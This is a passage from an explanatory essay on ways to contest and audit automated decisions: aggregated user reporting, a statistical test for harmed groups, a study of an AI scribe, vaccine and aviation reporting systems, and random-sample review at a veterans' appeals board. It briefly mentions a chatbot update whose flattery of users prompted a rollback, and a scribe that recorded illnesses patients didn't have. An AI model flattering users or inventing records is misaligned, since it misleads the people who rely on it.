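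Abiri proposes an impartial second review with published deadlines and "remedies that fix both outcomes and rules". Existing European dispute bodies can't impose such remedies, but their decisions can still reveal a pattern. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with 65% of the removals it reviewed under platforms' rules on restricted goods. Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms could use such results to adjust the thresholds at which their software acts, or to retrain moderators. They give no example of a platform that has done so, and Meta has little reason to, since it doesn't carry out most of the rulings. The president of Australia's new tribunal, however, can demand a reply from the agency when he reports a pattern.

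People can also complain together. BEUC's *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns* describes how European consumer groups gave the Commission evidence about scams on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission later issued preliminary findings that Meta had failed to reduce the risk. A joint complaint like this addresses the system directly and does not depend on each victim filing a dispute. In the United States, public-interest groups coordinated several lawsuits against the chatbot company Character.AI over harm to teenagers. The company restricted minors' access before any of the suits had ended.

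The criticism is therefore right about a single individual remedy but too pessimistic about many used together, which produce evidence and sometimes pressure. Because these remedies don't oblige anyone to combine the evidence, Article 72 may matter more than the right to an explanation.

### Who holds the technical record

Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that has to explain a decision often doesn't have the information to do so. A lender may buy its software from one company, which uses a model from a second and data from a third. The lender's logs often record the system's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the instructions it received, the documents it retrieved or the threshold for refusal. If the supplier updates the model between a refusal in spring and a complaint in autumn, the lender may be unable to reproduce the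 decision.

Eder and colleagues report that some platforms struggle to trace their own moderation decisions from beginning to end, even though they own the whole system. This may be one innocent reason why Appeals Centre Europe receives so little from them.

The Court of Justice partly addressed this problem in the SCHUFA case by treating the credit score itself as a decision, which let the borrower question the agency that calculated it. Otherwise she would have had to question the lender, which generally didn't know how the score was calculated. Once the postponed rules apply, the AI Act will also require organisations using high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Six months is short, because a dispute may take most of that time to begin.

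Another response is to hold the company responsible for missing records. Default decisions do this in principle, because a platform loses if it can't or won't produce the post. If these decisions were binding, platforms would probably produce many of the posts they now say they can't locate. Binding defaults would sometimes restore accounts that deserved suspension, so they would need an exception for dangerous material.

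A reviewer can also often correct a decision without the technical record. Appeals Centre Europe only had to look at the Czech photograph and read Meta's rule on nudity. But to keep Facebook from removing the next blurred nude, Meta would have to find out whether a person or software had removed this one, and why.

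## Collecting reports and checking random samples

Facebook restored one of the Czech photographer's photos, but her case didn't show how many other blurred nudes the company had wrongly removed. An operator or outside observer could try to find out by collecting reports about the same system and searching them for patterns, or by checking a random sample of decisions, including those nobody contested.

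### What a reporting system needs

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes the first design, proposed in 2025 and revised in June 2026. Every report concerns one "evaluated system", such as ChatGPT or a bank's loan software. Reports come from the "affected population", which can include people who never chose the system, such as a patient or a ChatGPT user's family. The administrator who collects the reports may be the system's operator, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a charity or government agency.

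The design requires that people can report specific experiences, that the administrator combines these reports over time to describe how the system behaves, and that the administrator acts when certain results appear. The second and third requirements are meant to stop complaints getting lost after an agency records them, as most did in the example of the cook's housing benefit.

Several existing methods look similar but do something else.

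| Method | What it does | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Lists news events involving any AI system | The events concern too many systems to describe the behaviour of one |
| Bug bounties | Reward people who report faults | Developers usually deal with each fault separately |
| Red-teaming | Has selected testers try to provoke bad behaviour | It mostly happens before release, and ordinary users can't join |
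| Clio, Anthropic's usage analysis | Groups Claude conversations by subject | It covers ordinary conversations, not just those that users report as problems |

Dai and colleagues also discuss a 2025 proposal by Longpre and others for flaw disclosure, an organised way for people to report faults to a developer. The proposal classifies existing methods, reviews the law, and includes a worksheet for reports and a sample procedure for handling them. Dai and colleagues would use much of this in their own design, but flaw disclosure alone doesn't require anyone to combine the reports or act on the overall result.

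One good report is enough to prove some faults. A programmer who entered the cook's pay dates would get the same wrong refusal every time. Discrimination is harder to prove from a single report, because a lender may have had many reasons to refuse one Black applicant, and only a comparison with other applicants will reveal a pattern.

Social media sometimes brings individual reports together. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts helped cause the GPT-4o rollback, and that this was partly luck, because the model's flattery affected almost everyone and was easy to joke about. Around the same time, people on Reddit described severe mental health crises that seemed to come from long use of ChatGPT, but their accounts got no comparably quick response. Those crises were also harder to fix, since they had begun before the April update. Even so, a fault that affects few people and is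 dull to read about is unlikely to spread online.

### Finding a harmed group

In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) developed a statistical test for whether a system harms some groups more than others. The test compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who uses the system or is subject to its decisions. The administrator flags the group if the first share is more than β times the second, where β is a chosen threshold.

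A group can be overrepresented because the system harms its members more often, or because they send more reports for each harm. The two effects multiply:

share of reports ÷ share of population = relative risk × relative reporting

A group's relative risk is its rate of harm divided by the average rate. Its relative reporting is its number of reports per harm divided by the average number.

Suppose workers with four-weekly pay make up 10% of a benefits agency's claimants but send 30% of the complaints, three times their share. If the agency assumes that they send at most 1.5 times the average number of complaints per wrong decision, the software must be wrong about them at least twice as often as average.

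The reports alone can't show whether that assumption is right. The test also does little to protect people who rarely complain. If a group suffers twice the average rate of harm but reports each harm half as often, its share of the reports equals its share of the population, and the test doesn't detect the extra harm. Felstiner and colleagues raised this problem about class and education.

The administrator will also want to check for patterns after every report, but anyone who checks often enough with an ordinary test will eventually mistake chance for a pattern. Dai and colleagues compared several tests that allow for repeated checks and judged the best compromise to be one that works like a series of bets.

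Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets each time that the next complaint will come from a worker with four-weekly pay. The agency has set β at 2, so it wants to know whether these workers send more than 20% of complaints. With suitable stakes, each complaint from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.4, and every other complaint multiplies it by 0.9. If the group sends exactly 20%, a bet multiplies his money by an average of 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so he should expect to gain nothing.

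A theorem called Ville's inequality says that such a gambler has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever reaching $290. An agency that tests 29 groups, and flags one only when its gambler reaches $290, therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever flagging any group by accident. If workers with four-weekly pay really send half the complaints, their gambler will typically get there after about 50. (The actual method adjusts the stakes as reports arrive.)

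The researchers applied their tests to reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination in VAERS, the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. Men aged 18 to 29 would have triggered the first alarm after 34 to 111 reports, between 22 February and 20 April 2021, depending on the test and the value of β. Boys aged 12 to 17 would have followed in May or June, after 241 to 612 reports. Regulators did not authorise the vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds until May.

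The tests picked out the groups that later studies confirmed, using only a small number of reports. However, the researchers already knew which condition to look for. In early 2021, doctors' accounts of individual cases would first have had to draw attention to myocarditis. A group could also be overrepresented because its members get the condition more often anyway, with or without the vaccine.

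Loan decisions were a harder test. Nobody had collected complaints about them, so the researchers simulated complaints using 2019 records from three large American lenders. They counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to income, and they divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. The table shows averages for the betting test over repeated simulations.

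| Who complains | β = 1.2: reports before first alarm | Relative risk of flagged group | β = 1.8: reports before first alarm | Relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly people with weak finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The flagged groups had been harmed at well above the average rate, even when most complaints came from people with weak finances. But requiring stronger evidence multiplied the number of reports needed by 11 to 26. In one setting, a faster test flagged groups whose relative risk averaged only 1.05.

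In these simulations, a person's chance of complaining depended only on finances, so the simulations did not test what happens when people of one race or age have learned not to bother complaining.

### Doctors' comments on an AI scribe

An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied physicians' comments about Abridge's scribe in a large American hospital system. The data covered 470 physicians and 50,123 appointments between June 2024 and October 2025. Physicians could comment on each draft in the app, and they left 467 comments, fewer than one per 100 appointments. Only 55 physicians commented, and one wrote 151 of the comments.

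The researchers removed 77 comments that were unrelated to safety and used software to group the other 390 by subject. The largest group, with 72 comments, was about medication problems such as misspelt drug names, wrong doses and poor instructions for gradually reducing a dose. Other comments included reports that the scribe had recorded conditions the patient didn't have, or had confused the patient's words with those of someone else in the room.

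The second-largest group, with 67 comments, was about sleep medicine. Its size seems to reflect one sleep specialist who commented often, so it doesn't show that the scribe is especially bad at sleep medicine. In a first attempt at sorting the comments, the software set aside 148 as noise, although many clearly raised safety problems.

The comments are good evidence that the scribe made potentially dangerous mistakes, but they can't show how often it did so. The 72 comments about medication amount to 0.14% of appointments, but a busy doctor may correct a wrong dose without reporting it. Patients were not part of this feedback system, although a patient might notice at once that her notes list an illness she has never had.

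Dai and colleagues also analysed survey answers from 279 physicians who used scribes from several companies. Some said the scribe reduced mistakes because they no longer had to type while listening. A hospital that collected only complaints would miss this benefit, and might withdraw a scribe that made fewer mistakes than doctors did when they typed their own notes.

### Lessons from vaccine and aviation reporting

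*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that audits before release may not prevent every incident, partly because new abilities can emerge unexpectedly after release. Medicine and aviation have dealt with a similar problem for decades. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, surveys studies of reporting systems in health, transport and digital security, and compares the rules of 11 such systems, including VAERS and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

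| | VAERS | ASRS |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Health problems after vaccination | Near misses and other safety problems |
| Who runs it | Two federal health agencies | The space agency NASA, with the aviation regulator |
| Who reports | Mostly volunteers, with some duties on health workers | Volunteers |
| Protection | From civil liability, for manufacturers and health workers | From civil liability and the regulator's penalties, including suspension of a pilot's certificate |
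| Public access | Yes | Anonymised reports only |

A pilot who reports her own mistake gives the authorities evidence against herself. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) reduces this risk by protecting her from penalties and by having her send the report to NASA, which doesn't issue her certificate. Some careless pilots avoid punishment as a result, but the regulator learns about near misses that might otherwise go unrecorded.

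Officials can compare the number of VAERS reports with the number of people vaccinated. Without that second number, nobody could tell whether 34 cases of myocarditis were many or few. Officials also watch for side effects that people report unusually often and investigate any they find.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also receives many complaints, but it forwards each one to the company concerned, which must respond. Researchers have found worrying patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement or legislation that had resulted from such findings. A customer may therefore get a response even though the company continues the practice she complained about.

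These lessons apply only partly to AI. A charity that collects reports about a chatbot usually doesn't know how many people use it or what they use it for, because the company holds that data. Most users have less to fear from reporting than a pilot does, but also less reason to make the effort. Professionals may be closer to the pilot's position. A doctor who reports that an AI scribe invented a diagnosis may have to admit that she signed the notes without noticing the error.

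Gailmard and colleagues recommend requiring AI developers to report a short list of severe events, while users and other companies report lesser harms voluntarily. A broader requirement could overwhelm the authorities with trivial reports. The researchers would use existing systems where possible, so that faults in AI medical devices go to the medical regulator and faults in aviation go to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Mandatory reporting has a precedent in transport, where developers of automated driving systems have had to report crashes to the US road safety regulator within a day.

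A short list works for known dangers but is less useful for discovering new ones, so the voluntary part of the system would have to accept almost any complaint. Even with legal protection, voluntary systems miss many events.

### Checking cases that nobody contested

A random sample doesn't depend on anyone deciding to complain. Suppose the cook's agency makes 20,000 decisions a year, 1,000 of them wrong. It picks 400 at random, and experienced staff decide each one again from the original documents. If they find 20 errors, the estimated error rate is 5%, and the usual formula gives a 95% range:

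0.05 ± 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400) = 0.05 ± 0.021

The agency can therefore estimate that roughly 3% to 7% of its decisions are wrong, or about 600 to 1,400 a year. If it repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true rate. The agency also finds 20 wrong decisions in the sample without claimants having to do anything, while complaints brought 12 to someone able to act.

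Based on the appeals alone, the share of wrong denials at the invented insurer with 1,000 denials could be anywhere between 8% and 98%. A random sample of 400 denials would give a range at most about ten percentage points wide.

The precision depends mainly on the size of the sample. A sample of 400 would give nearly the same range for two million decisions as for 20,000, so the share of decisions that need checking falls as a system grows. Halving the width of the range, however, takes four times as many cases.

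Samples are also bad at finding rare faults. If a fault affects one decision in 10,000, a sample of 400 decisions has a 96% chance of missing it. In a system that makes a million decisions a year, that fault would harm about 100 people.

To find the cook's error, the reviewers also have to compare the refusal with the benefit law, not the software's own rules, and look at her payslips.

### The veterans' appeals experiment

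The US Board of Veterans' Appeals hears cases from veterans who disagree with decisions about their benefits, mostly disability benefits. Its human judges decide very large numbers of cases. A veteran who loses can appeal again to an independent court, which can reverse the decision or send it back for the Board to reconsider.

For years the Board had its own staff lawyers review a random 5% to 10% of draft decisions. If they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) used this as a natural experiment in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*. Because the Board chose the drafts at random, any later difference between reviewed and unreviewed cases should have come from the review.

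The researchers used records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016 and found that review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court sent cases back. With so many cases, they could measure this precisely, so they are unlikely to have missed a large benefit.

Ho and colleagues concluded from internal records that the programme probably failed by design. Reviewers were supposed to correct errors, but every error they recorded lowered the Board's "accuracy" rate. The Board told Congress and the public that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate. According to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, these figures affected the Board's funding.

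The reviewers counted errors leniently. Two of the researchers write in SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that reviewers found defective reasoning one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions. When veterans appealed decisions that reviewers had marked error-free, the court sent back or reversed about three-quarters of them.

The one-sixth figure is stronger evidence because it comes from comparing two judgements of the same cases, while the three-quarters figure covers only decisions that veterans chose to appeal.

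The earlier sample of 400 shows how much the definition of an error can matter. Suppose the Board's reviewers find 20 errors and report 95% accuracy, but the court would find fault with six times as many decisions. The error rate by the court's standard is then 30%, far outside the range of 3% to 7%. That range accounts for chance in which cases were sampled, but not for errors the reviewers overlook. A larger sample would narrow the range but still leave out those errors.

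Judges who knew that any draft might be reviewed may have taken more care with all of them. The experiment could not detect this, because it compared reviewed decisions with unreviewed ones and both would have improved equally. But a general improvement seems unlikely, given how often the court continued to send cases back.

David Ames, one of the researchers, had run the Board's review office. He told SIEPR that the Board was wasting some of its best lawyers on "an essentially arbitrary number". His experience makes his account valuable, but he had come to distrust the programme he was judging.

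### What the Board changed

*VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a later investigation of the Board by the US government's audit office (GAO), described similar problems. In the 2022 financial year, reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 sampled drafts (8.1%) in one category of appeals. But they counted a mistake only if they considered it "undebatable" and both the team's chief and most of its members agreed. Over the previous few years, the court had sent back, at least in part, about 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed.

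A veteran whose case the court sends back to the Board doesn't necessarily deserve the benefit. About three-quarters of the court's reasons for returning cases concerned inadequate explanations, a term that officials said the law doesn't define. Lawyers for the two sides also often agree to return a case before any judge examines it. However, GAO found that the Board had not fully analysed why the court kept returning cases, so the Board couldn't say how many of the problems it could have prevented.

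The reviewers' feedback reached the judges, who could act on it but were free to ignore it. The Board didn't track whether they corrected the errors.

GAO later reported that the Board had adopted written procedures in December 2024. Judges now have ten days to say whether they will correct an error, and the Board calculates how many agree. It also renamed its accuracy rate the "quality assurance rate". Officials said early results showed that most judges accepted the corrections. This is progress, but because the reviewers are lenient, a decision can still be wrong when the judge agrees with them. As of March 2025, the Board still had no complete plan for studying the causes of common errors, and it had rejected a recommendation to study whether judges decide similar cases consistently.

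Random samples have revealed more when reviewers applied a standard that didn't protect the organisation's record. Two examples are the inspector general's review of Medicare denials and the Dutch government's check of its own findings of malice or gross negligence.

### Reports and samples compared

| | Collected reports | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown problems | People can describe faults nobody thought to test for | Reviewers find only what they recognise as an error, and few rare faults |
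| Representativeness | Depends on who notices and reports | Good, if every decision has a known chance of selection |
| Cost | Cheap to receive, but slow to sort and verify | Expensive per case, but the number of cases can stay fixed |
| False or organised reports | Can create a false pattern | Can't affect which cases are chosen |
| Who must act | The operator, perhaps under pressure from an outside administrator | The operator, or an authority that can obtain its files and order changes |

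The statistical test for harmed groups is seriously vulnerable to organised reporting. In the example with the gambler, 17 complaints in a row from workers with four-weekly pay would turn his $1 into more than $290 and trigger the test's alarm. A trade union could organise those complaints in an afternoon. Its members might all be telling the truth, and a union may be the best way for them to be heard, but their complaints would no longer show how common the fault was.

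An administrator should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof. It could check a random selection of the reports against the operator's files. It should not discard complaints just because they arrive together, since people affected by the same fault may well talk to one another.

Collecting reports and checking random samples work better together. Suppose a fault wrongly denies benefits to 100 people among a million, and all of them are among 2,000 workers with an unusual pay pattern. A random sample of 400 from the full million would almost certainly miss the fault. But if a few people mention the pay pattern in their complaints, the agency can check 100 random cases from those 2,000 and expect to find about five errors. It would then know which group to review and roughly how many people to repay.

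Neither method forces an operator to change anything. A company that collects reports about its own product can fix it quickly, but it can also hide embarrassing results. A hospital that buys an AI scribe can't rewrite the software, though it can complain to the supplier, warn its doctors or stop using it. An outside group may only be able to publicize its findings or sue. It also needs money to continue, and Dai and colleagues note that many outside auditors disappear.

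### What people have tried on AI systems

As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public system for AI in mainstream use that met their definition. The scribe study came fairly close to their design, but it analysed old comments. Its researchers' long-term goal is a system that spots safety problems as they arise. The test for harmed groups has so far been demonstrated only on historical vaccine reports and simulated loan complaints.

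Some narrower projects have collected people's experiences of real systems. In a 2021 study, Mozilla asked volunteers to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos and that people who didn't speak English were affected most. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its recommendations as a result.

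FairFare collects data on ride-hailing drivers' pay. Dai and colleagues report that its statistics helped drivers organise and directly influenced legislation. Drivers already suspected that they were underpaid, but the companies could dismiss one driver's story more easily than figures from many.

Anthropic's study of disempowerment in Claude conversations is closer to checking random samples, because it didn't depend on users complaining. But Anthropic was using its own model to examine its own product. There is also no equivalent of benefit law to settle whether a chatbot's answer was wrong, so the choice of standard matters even more than it did at the veterans' board.

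In July 2025 the White House called for better ways to respond to AI incidents, but Gailmard and colleagues point out that its plan did not include a full reporting system.

Without waiting for a law, a hospital that already receives doctors' comments about a scribe could also invite patients to report mistakes in their notes. If it keeps recordings of appointments and patients agree, it could compare a random sample of the recordings with the scribe's drafts. Doctors who don't work for the supplier should do the checking, and they should count every wrong dose, including those that a colleague corrected before signing the note.
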